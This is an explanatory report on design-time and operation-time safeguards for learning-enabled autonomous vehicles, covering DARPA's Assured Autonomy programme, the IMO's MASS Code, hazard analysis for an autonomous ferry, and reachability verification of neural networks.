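# Design-Time and Operation-Time Safeguards for Autonomous Systems at Sea and in Other Domains

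## Learned components in vehicles, and the two times at which risk can be reduced

An autonomous vehicle is a ship, submersible, aircraft or car that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements with little or no human direction. The people responsible for it can reduce the risk of an accident at two times. Design time is the period before the vehicle enters service, and includes training, analysis, testing and approval. Operation time, also called runtime, is when the vehicle is on a mission. Design-time safeguards include proofs about the vehicle's software and tests in a simulator. Operation-time safeguards include software that monitors the vehicle for signs of trouble, a simpler backup controller, a predefined safe state and a person who can take over.

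Both kinds of safeguard have become harder to build as vehicles have come to use more machine learning. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) describe perception, localization, planning and control as the core building blocks of ground, air and underwater vehicles, and note that developers increasingly implement them with machine learning. A learned component, which many engineers call a "learning-enabled component" (LEC), is one whose behaviour comes from training on data.

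### From sonar to thruster

One much-studied case is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that must follow and inspect a pipeline on the seabed without a map of the area. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked on this kind of task with the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the work. The groups used several versions of the vehicle, so details differ between publications.

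Underwater vehicles sense mostly with sonar. Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* that water absorbs radio waves quickly, which rules out radar and satellite positioning below the surface, and that cameras need light, clear water and a short distance to the object. An active sonar emits pulses of sound. The echo's delay gives the distance to an object, and its strength helps identify the object. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) simulated a vehicle with six thrusters, one forward-looking and two side-looking sonars, an inertial measurement unit, an altimeter, an odometer, a pressure sensor and a GPS receiver.

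The sonar image goes first to a perception network. In *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2020), this is a convolutional neural network that assigns every pixel to a class such as pipeline, seafloor or obstacle. The developers trained it by supervised learning on correctly labelled images. A second, much smaller network then chooses how to steer. It was trained by reinforcement learning. Over many simulated missions it tried different actions, a reward function scored the results, and the training algorithm adjusted the network to favour higher-scoring actions.

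A diagram in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, shows the rest of the chain. The perception network passes on information about the pipe and any obstacle, and the control network turns this into a reference speed and heading. A conventional PID controller then corrects the vehicle in proportion to the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. If the perception network mistakes a ridge of rock for the pipeline, the PID controller will steer accurately along the rock, because it receives only a speed and a heading and cannot detect the mistake.

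The vehicle of Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues has another learned component outside this chain, which is part of the vehicle's safeguards. A small network uses efficiency data to estimate whether a thruster is failing. It reports which thruster is affected, the degree of damage and its confidence to a contingency manager, a program that can shift work to the other thrusters, send the vehicle home or bring it to the surface.

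### Why ordinary assurance fails

Sandeep Neema, a programme manager at DARPA, defined assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence" (Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*). Engineers usually present it as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The argument starts from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. For the pipeline vehicle, Hartsell and colleagues defined the hazard as operating among static obstacles. An obstacle nearer than the desired 30 metres was a threat, and one nearer than 5 metres meant the vehicle had lost control of the hazard. The assurance case must then show, with test results and analyses, that the vehicle keeps such events rare enough.

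Engineers build a model of a system, prove properties of the model, run simulations and test the finished product. This works well for conventional systems. Neema considered the result limited only by the accuracy of the models and the coverage of the tests, provided that the system does not learn and operates in a well-characterized environment. A manually operated electronic brake meets these conditions, but a brake that a neural network applies when it detects an obstacle does not.

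Verification needs a specification, and nobody can write a complete one for the perception network. A requirement for the whole vehicle is easy to state. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, count the vehicle as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe, the range of its side-looking sonar, for the next 30 seconds. No comparable rule defines which patterns of echoes are a pipeline, and there would be little need for the network if an engineer could write one.

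In reinforcement learning, the reward function takes the place of a specification, and it can be wrong without anyone noticing. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) gives the example of an agent that seems to have learned to reach a goal square but has actually learned to reach green squares. A control network trained only with the pipe on its left might likewise have learned something narrower than "follow the pipe".

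The training data are also incomplete. High accuracy on a test set is reassuring only if future inputs resemble past ones, but Ellis and colleagues expect vehicles in the field to meet new situations in which they must still act. The problem is worse for sonar, because Aubard and colleagues found few open datasets, and the images contain noise from the vehicle itself, other sonars, marine life, and echoes off the surface and bottom. Even a change of sonar brand can cause a network to make errors.

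Simulation can supply more data, but simulators don't match the sea exactly. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) faced a similar mismatch between two simulations. Their detailed simulator of the pipeline task was too slow to produce enough training data, so they trained the controllers on a simplified model and then had to estimate how much the risk rose in the detailed one.

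Developers also cannot practically prove safety through testing. For road vehicles, Neema cited a RAND Corporation estimate that this would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and 6 billion dollars. DARPA (2017) likewise estimated that proving safety by comparing accident rates would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and had very little confidence in simulation where accidents are rare and severe. Underwater vehicles gain experience even more slowly, because their missions are long and few such vehicles exist.

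Finally, conditions change after a system is approved. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* points out that existing standards assume a system stops learning once it is deployed. Freezing the network satisfies that assumption, but thrusters still wear, currents shift, and sediment buries part of a pipe that was visible during the tests.

### Losing the pipe in murky water

Suppose the perception network uses a camera, and a current stirs up sediment from the seabed until the image turns grey. The network still assigns every pixel to a class, because it can produce no other kind of output, so the control network receives a direction to a pipe that is no longer visible. The vehicle then wanders off course or hits something hidden by the sediment.

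At design time, the developers can add murky images to the training data, simulate missions in which visibility falls, or forbid missions below a certain visibility. They can also choose sonar, which keeps working in turbid water, but its data is noisy and training data for it is scarce. These measures make the failure less likely, but the developers still cannot know in advance how clear the water will be on a particular day.

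A monitor is software that watches a component or the whole vehicle during operation and signals when a condition fails. The monitor of Karsai and colleagues measures how much each new input differs from the training data, and their illustration for the underwater vehicle has the label "Pipe Visibility Lost". After the alarm, the vehicle can switch to another sensor, slow down, or abandon the inspection and surface. The monitor cannot make the water clearer or recover the time the vehicle lost following a false pipe before the alarm.

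Engineers design how a vehicle responds to an alarm, and they can check that response in advance. Many robots use a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of checks and actions that the software works through at every clock signal, or tick. In *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2024), for instance, a low battery makes the vehicle abort its mission, surface and hold its position. *BehaVerify* (2022) describes an exhaustive check of such a tree for an underwater vehicle in a DARPA project. Five warnings could occur: low battery, emergency stop, home reached, obstacle and sensor degradation. For every warning except "home reached", the tool proved that some surfacing action starts in the same tick. A stricter property, that each warning starts its own surfacing action, held only for the low-battery warning. With the best encoding,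 each pair of checks took less than four seconds.

So a sensor-degradation warning makes this vehicle surface. But the proof covers only what happens once the warning is set, and whether murky water sets it depends on the monitor. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the tool, which its developers have also used to verify runtime monitors.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

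DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a research programme on this problem, on 16 August 2017. Its aim was "continual assurance", in which developers would give assurance provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate it at operation time as the system and its surroundings changed. Neema divided the programme's plan between design time and operation time, and split the work into four technical areas.

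- *Design for assurance* covered tools for modelling and verifying learning systems, simulations that provoke unexpected behaviour, and the automatic generation of monitors.
- *Assurance monitoring and control* covered learning methods that respect safety limits, monitors that enforce those limits during a mission, and monitors that detect when incoming data drift away from the training data.
- *Dynamic assurance* was to turn the assurance case from a document into a formal object that a computer can re-evaluate while the vehicle is running.
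- *Integration and experimentation platforms* supplied the vehicles, the simulators and the challenge problems, which are defined tasks for comparing assurance methods.

Teams chosen for the platforms could not also win contracts in the other areas, so the people who set the tasks were separate from those whose tools were being tested. Neema's sample platform was an autonomous surface ship that had to obey the collision regulations. The plan had three phases with rising numerical targets, and teams eventually tested their tools on aircraft, on land vehicles and underwater.

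The areas share an idea that Neema called conditional evidence. Verification at design time establishes that a set of assumptions, A, implies a safety property, φ, such as staying 10 to 50 metres from the pipe, but it does not establish A. An ordinary assurance case takes A for granted, whereas conditional evidence supports the safety claim only while A holds and requires monitors to keep checking A during the mission. The design tools must therefore produce both a result and a list of conditions for the monitors to check.

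Ruchkin and colleagues worked this out for the pipeline vehicle, where A has two parts. First, the vehicle must be at a distance and heading from which the proof succeeded. Second, it must move and sense as the mathematical model predicts, with errors in the measured heading inside a fixed range. In their simulations, a fin sometimes jams and the vehicle turns more slowly than the model allows. The second assumption is then false, so the guarantee no longer holds even though the proof contains no error. The vehicle may still get through safely.

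If evidence holds only under very narrow conditions, a monitor that checks those conditions will raise alarms all the time. Ruchkin and colleagues remark, for example, that a proof assuming perfect sensors would almost never apply to a real vehicle. The monitor will also miss any condition that nobody wrote down. Slides from a Software Certification Consortium (2023) meeting still listed "deciding what to monitor and update" among the tasks in building an assurance case that changes during operation.

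### What is different at sea

Vessels respond slowly. Ruchkin and colleagues' pipeline controller issues one command every two seconds, while Karsai and colleagues' simulated emergency-braking system for cars samples its sensors every twentieth of a second. This slowness leaves more time for computation, but corrections also take longer to have an effect. In the pipeline task, the vehicle starts 12 to 22 metres from the pipe, heading towards it, and must turn sharply before the distance falls below 10 metres. A monitor that reported only actual violations would be useless here, so the safety condition covers the next 30 seconds.

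Stopping is a weaker remedy at sea than on land. When something obscured the camera of a test aircraft in the DARPA programme, the aircraft stopped on the ground until it could safely continue. A vessel needs distance to lose its speed. Rule 6 of the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, requires a speed at which a vessel can "be stopped within a distance appropriate to the prevailing circumstances and conditions", as worded in Portreath Harbour's *Section I*. Once stopped, a vessel drifts with wind and current and may lie in another ship's path. To hold its position, it needs working thrusters and a good estimate of where it is.

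That estimate is often poor underwater. Water absorbs satellite positioning signals, so the vehicle has to work out its location from its own speed, heading and depth, and the error grows until the vehicle surfaces for a new fix. Water also absorbs other radio signals, so a human operator cannot simply take over at depth. Surface ships have radio, but one remote operator may supervise several of them through delayed or degraded links, according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025).

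The drafters of the COLREGs had human crews in mind. Rule 5 requires a look-out "by sight and hearing", as summarized in *COLREG* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Rule 2(a), in the text of the Irish Statute Book, holds vessels and crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". When two vessels risk a collision, the rules typically make one the give-way vessel, which must change course visibly, and the other the stand-on vessel, which must keep its course and speed. But avoiding the collision takes precedence over these roles, and the stand-on vessel must manoeuvre if the other does too little. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) emphasizes that the rules address only pairs of vessels. A third ship can therefore leave one vessel with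 two conflicting roles.

A programmer has to replace this judgement with numbers. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) contains a formula for three of the encounter rules, under which the give-way vessel must, if an encounter persists, complete its manoeuvre within a time *t* and resolve the collision risk within 2*t*. The COLREGs contain no value for *t*. Choosing one is a decision about good seamanship, and a proof that the vessel meets the formula shows good seamanship only if *t* was chosen well. This applies to hand-written collision-avoidance programs as much as to learned ones. Under the IMO's new code for autonomous cargo ships, in effect since July 2026 but not yet mandatory, a person remains answerable for such decisions, because the master retains overall responsibility for the ship, whether on board or ashore (IMO, *New international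 framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

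## Setting the limits of operation and designing the ship around them

Designers of an autonomous ship start with a concept of operations, or ConOps. This document describes what the ship will do, where and in what conditions it will sail, which functions will run without human intervention, and who will supervise them. The designers use the ConOps to identify hazards. Based on those hazards, they set limits on where and how the ship may sail, and then design the architecture, meaning the arrangement of sensors, computers, machinery and people. They usually repeat these steps, because a hazard found late can force a change to the ConOps.

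IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) contains a ConOps template, definitions and an approval process. The Code covers only cargo ships, but its terms also suit other vessels. A small passenger ferry is a good example because its job is simple.

Suppose an electric ferry carries twelve passengers across a harbour at 3 metres per second, just under six knots. A learned component finds small craft in the camera images, a conventional program plans the crossing, and an operator supervises from a remote operations centre (ROC) ashore. This example is invented, but the type is common. *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) found seven small passenger ferries among 47 autonomous and remotely operated projects. DNV, a Norwegian company that sets technical rules for ships and checks that they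 comply, carried out the study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA).

### Finding and ranking the hazards

Traditional hazard analysis considers how each component could break. But an autonomous ferry can hit a kayak with nothing broken, if the network fails to detect the kayak and the planner correctly follows a path that wrongly appears clear. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas described in a 2018 handbook, therefore focuses on commands.

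The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the ferry, one loss is the death of a person in another craft, and the matching hazard is that the ferry comes closer to a craft than the distance it needs to stop. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the ship and what information comes back. The planner commands the thrusters, the detection network informs the planner, and the operator can overrule the planner. The analysts then take each command and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the planner's command to stop, they might find these:

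- The planner does not give the command although a kayak is ahead.
- The planner gives the command without need, and the ferry halts in front of a larger ship.
- The planner gives the command too late.
- The planner cancels the command too early, and the ferry moves off with the kayak still at its bow.

Finally, they look for causes. The first of these failures could happen because low sun dazzles the cameras, the training data contained few kayaks, a message reaches the planner late, or the planner misclassifies the kayak as a wave. Each cause needs a different remedy, and better cameras would help with only some of them.

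STPA produces a long list of scenarios without ranking them. The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which DNV developed for EMSA between August 2020 and December 2024, adds a ranking. It has five parts: describing how the ship uses automation, analysing hazards, analysing mitigations, evaluating risk, and deciding on further controls. In EMSA's more detailed guide, the hazard analysis covers causes, the conditions that must also be present, restrictions on operation, and the severity of the worst outcome. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) gives a later revision.

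Engineers normally calculate risk as probability multiplied by consequence. EMSA's 2021 report abandons this formula because many failures of autonomous ships would come from software, and the probability of software failures is inherently hard to predict. A pump wears out at a rate that an engineer can estimate from records of similar pumps. A network that cannot detect kayaks against low sun may miss every kayak on a bright winter afternoon and none in summer, so its average failure rate depends on the season, the route and the number of kayakers.

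RBAT instead combines a judgement of how severe the worst outcome would be without mitigation with a judgement of how effective the mitigations are. In the report's example, a ship loses steering near the shore. Losing steering is the unsafe condition, the shore is the hazard, and running aground is the worst outcome. (DNV uses "hazard" for the source of harm, whereas in STPA it means a dangerous state of the ship.) For the ferry, the unsafe condition is sailing on towards an undetected craft, and the worst outcome is a death, even if kayakers rarely cross the route. The designers then have to show that their mitigations are effective enough for an outcome of that severity. DNV compared its criteria for acceptable risk with those in other safety standards, including some from other industries.

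Dropping probability removes an estimate that nobody could have defended, but the argument then depends mostly on the analysts' judgement of the mitigations. If they overrate one, the method has no accident frequency that could reveal the error.

### From hazards to limits

The missed kayak leads directly to a limit on speed. While the ferry reacts and brakes, both craft keep moving. Let *v* be the ferry's speed, *t* the delay before its thrusters reverse, *a* its deceleration, and *u* the speed of a kayak coming straight towards it. To stop in time, the ferry must detect the kayak at a distance of at least

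*R* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*)

The first two terms are the distance the ferry covers before and during braking, and the third is the distance the kayak covers in the same time. With a delay of 4 seconds, a deceleration of 0.15 metres per second squared and a kayak moving at 1.5 metres per second, the ferry needs 78 metres at its full speed of 3 metres per second. Cameras that detect kayaks at 100 metres are good enough. If the ferry relies on a lidar, or laser scanner, that detects them at only 60 metres, it must slow to about 2.4 metres per second. If the current makes the ferry hard to steer below 1.5 metres per second, it should not cross once the detection range drops below about 35 metres.

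The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs need evidence. The developers must measure the deceleration with a full load and a following current. The detection range of 100 metres is harder to establish, because a learned detector's range varies with the light, the waves and the colour of the kayak. The developers must also decide what share of kayaks it must detect at that range.

The IMO separates the limits of a function from the limits of the ship. An operational design domain (ODD) is "the design range in which a system can operate as intended", and each autonomous function or system has its own. A camera detector's ODD might exclude fog, darkness and low sun ahead. The operational envelope describes the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship. It covers the area of operation, weather, traffic, communications coverage, and the division of work between people and machines. It includes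 the ODDs of all relevant functions and must also cover every degraded state the designers can reasonably foresee.

| Conditions in the harbour | Camera detector | Ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight, kayaks visible at 100 m | Inside its ODD | Normal operation at up to 3 m/s |
| Low sun ahead, lidar range 60 m | Outside its ODD | Degraded state, inside the envelope, at up to 2.4 m/s |
| Fog, lidar range 25 m | Outside its ODD | Outside the envelope, so the ferry enters a fallback state, such as holding position clear of traffic |
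| The same fog, and the ferry cannot hold position | Outside its ODD | Unsafe state |

The second row shows how one function can leave its ODD while the ship stays within its envelope. The envelope contains every situation in which the functions that still work are enough for safe operation, possibly at a lower speed. If it were only the overlap of all the ODDs, the ferry would have to abandon its crossing every time one sensor failed. The lidar is enough at 2.4 metres per second, so a ferry that loses its cameras can continue within the envelope at that speed. This counts as a degraded state only if the designers analysed and tested operation without cameras at that speed beforehand.

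A fallback state is a predefined state that a ship enters when it cannot stay within its envelope. A ship is in an unsafe state if it has left its envelope because of faults or failures and has not reached a fallback state, or if it is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident. Contingency plans, such as sending a rescue boat to the ferry, apply when the fallback states are not enough.

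The Code's chapter on system design calls continued operation at reduced performance a "fallback state", although by the Code's own definitions it would usually be a degraded state. A designer who followed that chapter's wording might stop the ferry whenever the sun was low, or might treat slow sailing as the fallback and make no provision for fog.

Each autonomous system should also be able to detect whether it is inside its ODD. An anemometer is enough to check the wind speed, but a learned component also needs a monitor that compares its inputs with the training data.

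### An architecture that contains failures

The designers can now consider what happens if the ferry fails to detect a kayak, and add mitigations. The IMO prefers to eliminate hazards through inherently safe design where possible and to mitigate the rest. Designers can't remove kayakers from a harbour, but they can have the ferry sail slowly and give it a soft, rounded bow, which makes a collision less severe whatever the software does.

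The detection program could also compare successive images, so that a kayak missed in one may be detected in the next. RBAT classes this as an internal mitigation because it is part of the function that failed. It helps with a brief splash on the lens but not with low sun, which spoils every image for several minutes. An independent mitigation must work even when the original cause is still present. For example, a lidar with its own small computer could stop the thrusters directly whenever it detects an object within stopping distance. Low sun might not affect this lidar, and an error in the planner could not block its command.

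The operator ashore is another independent layer only if they have a source of information besides the dazzled cameras. Without one, the operator will probably miss the kayak too. A thermal camera would provide a separate view, as long as the radio link works and someone is watching. The last layer is the fallback state.

Two detectors are much less likely to miss the same object if their failures are independent. Suppose the camera detector and the lidar each miss one kayak in 100. With independent failures, both miss the same kayak once in 10,000 encounters. If half of each one's failures come from the same banks of fog, both miss it at least once in 200 encounters, which is at least 50 times as often. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition, such as fog, makes both detectors fail.

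Paragraph 7.9 of the Code addresses this problem. Mitigations should account for single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. They should consist mainly of independent layers, including fallback states, and "the number of such mitigation layers should be proportional to the risk". The paragraph gives no formula for that proportion, so the designers and the authority must agree on how many layers a risk of death requires, and whether a tired operator with a poor view of the situation counts as one.

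Redundancy, or having more than one means of doing the same job, protects against component failures, but identical copies do little to protect against errors in a learned component. Two copies of the same network will make the same mistake when given the same image. A second network trained on different data may make different mistakes, and a different kind of sensor is usually better still. Plain duplication helps more with other equipment. For example, the Code's provisions on communications include keeping the link between ship and ROC at full capacity after any single failure.

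Isolation keeps a failure in one part of the ship from spreading. On the ferry, designers can run the passenger information screens, the detection network and the thruster controller on separate computers, or reserve a fixed share of memory and processing time for each. A crash in the passenger screens then cannot delay a command to stop. Time stamps on messages let the planner reject old detections, and a watchdog timer can halt the ferry if the planner stops sending messages.

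The IMO applies the same principle across the ship. Non-navigation systems should not endanger the autonomous navigation system, and if the navigation system fails, the ship should be able to operate safely by other means. A fire confined to a compartment with no direct link to the ship's control should not cause a loss of control. If the compartment has such a link, the ship should remain under control or enter a fallback state. The stability monitoring system should tolerate single points of failure, and an independent function or a person should be able to supervise it continuously.

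Some failures remain despite these measures because they arise from the connections between components. Suppose a programmer tries to reduce false alarms by making the planner ignore any object that only one sensor detects. In low sun, the lidar detects the kayak but the cameras don't, so the planner discards the lidar's detection. Every component works as designed, yet the second sensor adds no protection. The Code calls this a systemic failure. Analysts using STPA can find it because they trace how information leads to a command, and the separate stopping line from the lidar to the thrusters prevents it.

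### Approval under the MASS Code

The Code turns this design work into a procedure between the submitter, usually the company that wants approval, and the administration of the country whose flag the ship flies. The aim is a level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", without a number for that level, and the two sides agree on criteria for each ship. The procedure has five steps, which may overlap:

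1. *Preliminary design development.* The submitter provides the ConOps, early design documents and a high-level risk assessment.
2. *Preliminary design approval.* The submitter adds a full risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and machines, an analysis of departures from existing rules, and a plan for verification and validation. The plan should cover unexpected inputs, faults and fallback states.
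3. *Testing, simulation and other methods of verification and validation.* Simulation can supply some of the evidence but should not replace full-scale tests. A provisional certificate can allow the ship to operate during the tests, within a set area and period and with extra mitigations.
4. *Final approval.* The submitter connects the test results to the plan and justifies the claim that the ship is as safe as a conventional one.
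5. *Operation.* If a change alters the ConOps, the submitter repeats the affected part of the risk assessment. The Code's example is an ROC that has approval for one ship and then takes on a second.

The order is sensible because the submitter must name the high-risk functions before choosing the tests. But the quality of the result depends heavily on the administration, which needs someone who can judge whether a detector's test images represent the harbour. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, some delegations warned that many developing countries have limited technical expertise for overseeing these ships.

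The Maritime Safety Committee, the IMO body responsible for ship safety, adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) explains that it applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The resolution also invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The Code also covers individual autonomous functions on crewed ships.

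The IMO plans a mandatory version within SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, the IMO expects to adopt this version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to the IMO's report on the May session. The Committee's working group also considered 2032 ambitious but kept the date for now.

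Before then, the IMO wants to collect data from ships that use the Code, during an "experience-building phase". DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that this phase need not be complete before the mandatory version is adopted, so some of the rules could become binding before the evidence on them has been collected. In May, the working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work. The Committee will take up that task, along with a reporting template and a database specification, at its next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026 according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Governments will therefore reach that session, five months after the Code took effect, without having agreed on which data to collect.

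In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) criticizes the Code, arguing that it generally covers risks to autonomous ships rather than risks that they cause. For example, a ship's sensors could accidentally gather sensitive information about a coastal state, or its equipment could interfere with communications ashore. Either could jeopardize the ship's right of innocent passage, which under the law of the sea lets it cross another country's territorial waters as long as it does not threaten that country's peace or security.

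Friedman worked from a draft, but the adopted chapter on risk assessment partly supports the criticism. Its opening paragraph mentions persons on board, the environment and the safety of the autonomous ship, but not people on other vessels. Read narrowly, it would cover the ferry's passengers but not the kayaker. Under other chapters, however, fallback responses should avoid harm to human life, other ships and infrastructure, and an action to avoid one collision should not create an intolerable risk for another ship. The criticism is therefore too broad for physical accidents, but it holds for unintended surveillance and radio interference, which the risk assessment chapter does not mention.

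### Whether a certified function may keep learning

All these steps assume that the ship in service is the one that passed the tests. For this reason, Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* that including learning among the capabilities of a safety-certified vehicle "is not realistic" at present. Approval establishes what a system can do when it enters service. If the system keeps learning after that, someone would have to prove that the changes have brought no new dangers. And if a full set of tests takes three weeks while the network changes every night, the results will always be for an older version than the one sailing.

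Murray and colleagues object to learning during operation but accept components that finish their training beforehand. They consider learned components most suitable for detecting and classifying objects, a fairly constrained task in which better sensors and algorithms can keep improving results. Choosing a manoeuvre is harder because the right action depends partly on what another ship's crew will do.

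Some researchers hold the opposite view, that a system isn't fully autonomous unless it can learn while acting. Murray and colleagues report that a NATO industrial advisory group defined its fourth level of autonomy as a learning system that can modify the rules governing its own behaviour. However, this definition does not explain how anyone could certify such a ship.

DARPA's idea of provisional assurance is a better reply, because conditions keep changing even when the network is frozen. Murray and colleagues themselves write that a model's performance is bound to change over its life, and they list deciding when to retrain as one of 17 challenges in developing learned components for a ship's awareness of its surroundings.

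Periodic updates can be a practical compromise between the two positions. The operator collects images during service, retrains the network ashore, tests the new version and installs it with the administration's consent. The network stays fixed between updates. The IMO's Code allows for such updates. It provides for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include updates that affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software, and for re-evaluation of the ConOps whenever software changes.

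That wording suits conventional programs better than learned ones. A retrained detector can be compatible, secure and stable and still miss more kayaks than the old one. The Code's chapter on software has no separate provisions for machine learning, so an administration would have to require a new accuracy test. The same chapter calls for software to be explainable in all its decision-making. Murray and colleagues describe techniques that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output, but they warn that operators may not understand the results.

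Murray and colleagues propose a narrower standard for approving a fixed network. The network need not be accurate in every situation, provided that it detects when its output is too uncertain and alerts a person in time. One method they describe, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network several times, randomly switching off some of its connections each time. If the answers vary widely, the uncertainty is high. This standard would make approval easier only if the warning is reliable. If low sun causes the network to give the same wrong answer on every run, the answers will vary little and the operator will receive no alert. The administration therefore has to see tests of the warning as well as of the detector.

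## Proving properties of neural networks before deployment

Once developers stop training a network, it is a fixed mathematical function made of many simple steps. A test evaluates this function on one input at a time, while reachability analysis evaluates it on a set of inputs at once, such as every distance between 10 and 20 metres combined with every bearing within 5 degrees of the bow. There are infinitely many such combinations, so no series of tests could cover them all.

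The engineer supplies the network, the set of possible inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. A program then computes, layer by layer, the reachable set, which contains every output those inputs can produce. If the reachable set and the unsafe set do not overlap, the network is safe for every input in the input set. An overlap does not always mean the network is unsafe. To save time, most programs compute an over-approximation, which is somewhat larger than the true reachable set, and the overlap may lie in the excess. The result is then unknown unless the program finds a counterexample, an actual input that produces an unsafe output.

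### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a very small network sets the speed of an underwater vehicle according to the position of an obstacle. (This example is invented.) The input *x* runs from −1, with the obstacle far to the left, through 0, with the obstacle dead ahead, to 1, with the obstacle far to the right. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

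*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

speed = 1 + 2*h*₁ + *h*₂

The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The vehicle therefore travels at 1 metre per second towards an obstacle directly ahead, at 2 when the obstacle is far to the left, and at 3 when it is far to the right. Suppose the vehicle's fins need a speed of at least 0.8 metres per second to steer, and its sonar works only at speeds up to 3.5. The network's output stays within both limits for every *x*, so a proof should be possible.

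The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a separate range for each neuron. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The speed then lies between 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. This proves the lower limit but not the upper one, although the upper one also holds. A speed of 4 would require the obstacle to be far to the left and far to the right at the same time. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same *x*.

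Splitting the input set solves the problem. For *x* between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is 0 and the speed lies between 1 and 2. For *x* between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is 0 and the speed lies between 1 and 3. Both ranges are safe, which completes the proof. Splitting every undecided case in this way is called branch and bound. One split is enough here, but the number of cases can double with every further split.

### Star sets

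A zonotope is a shape that preserves some of the dependence between neurons. It describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. A zonotope cannot represent the bend in a ReLU exactly, so it encloses *h*₁ in a sloping band between *x*/2 and *x*/2 + 1/2. The band for *h*₂ lies between −*x*/2 and −*x*/2 + 1/2. Combining these bands puts the speed between 1 + *x*/2 and 2.5 + *x*/2, or between 0.5 and 3 over the whole input range. The upper limit is now proved but the lower one is not, because the band for *h*₁ falls below zero when *x* is negative, although a ReLU's output is never negative.

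Star sets avoid both errors. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all points of the form

*c* + *α*₁*v*₁ + … + *α*ₘ*v*ₘ, where *Pα* ≤ *q*

Here *c* is an anchor point, the *v*'s are directions, and the inequalities *Pα* ≤ *q* limit how far a point can lie along each direction. A zonotope is the special case in which every *α* ranges independently from −1 to 1, so the shape is symmetric about its centre. General inequalities also allow asymmetric shapes. For *h*₁ the inequalities are *h*₁ ≥ 0, *h*₁ ≥ *x* and *h*₁ ≤ (*x* + 1)/2. They form a triangle with half the area of the zonotope's band and a quarter of the area of the interval method's rectangle.

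| Method | Computed speed (m/s) | At least 0.8? | At most 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 to 4 | Proved | Unknown |
| Zonotope | 0.5 to 3 | Unknown | Proved |
| Star set | 1 to 3 | Proved | Proved |

A program could combine the first two rows and prove both limits for this network. In a deep network, however, the excess from each layer carries into the next, so a tighter shape matters more.

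The multiplications and additions in a layer cause no error in a star set, because the program applies them to the anchor and the directions and leaves the inequalities unchanged. Only a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative causes difficulty. An exact analysis splits the star in two at each such neuron, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion stars. An approximate analysis keeps one star and adds the triangle's inequalities to it. Even then, finding the range of an output requires solving an optimization problem called a linear program, which makes stars slower than intervals.

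NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, combines these methods. According to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), NNV first runs the network on sample inputs to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a coarse approximation, then a finer one, and finally the exact analysis until time runs out.

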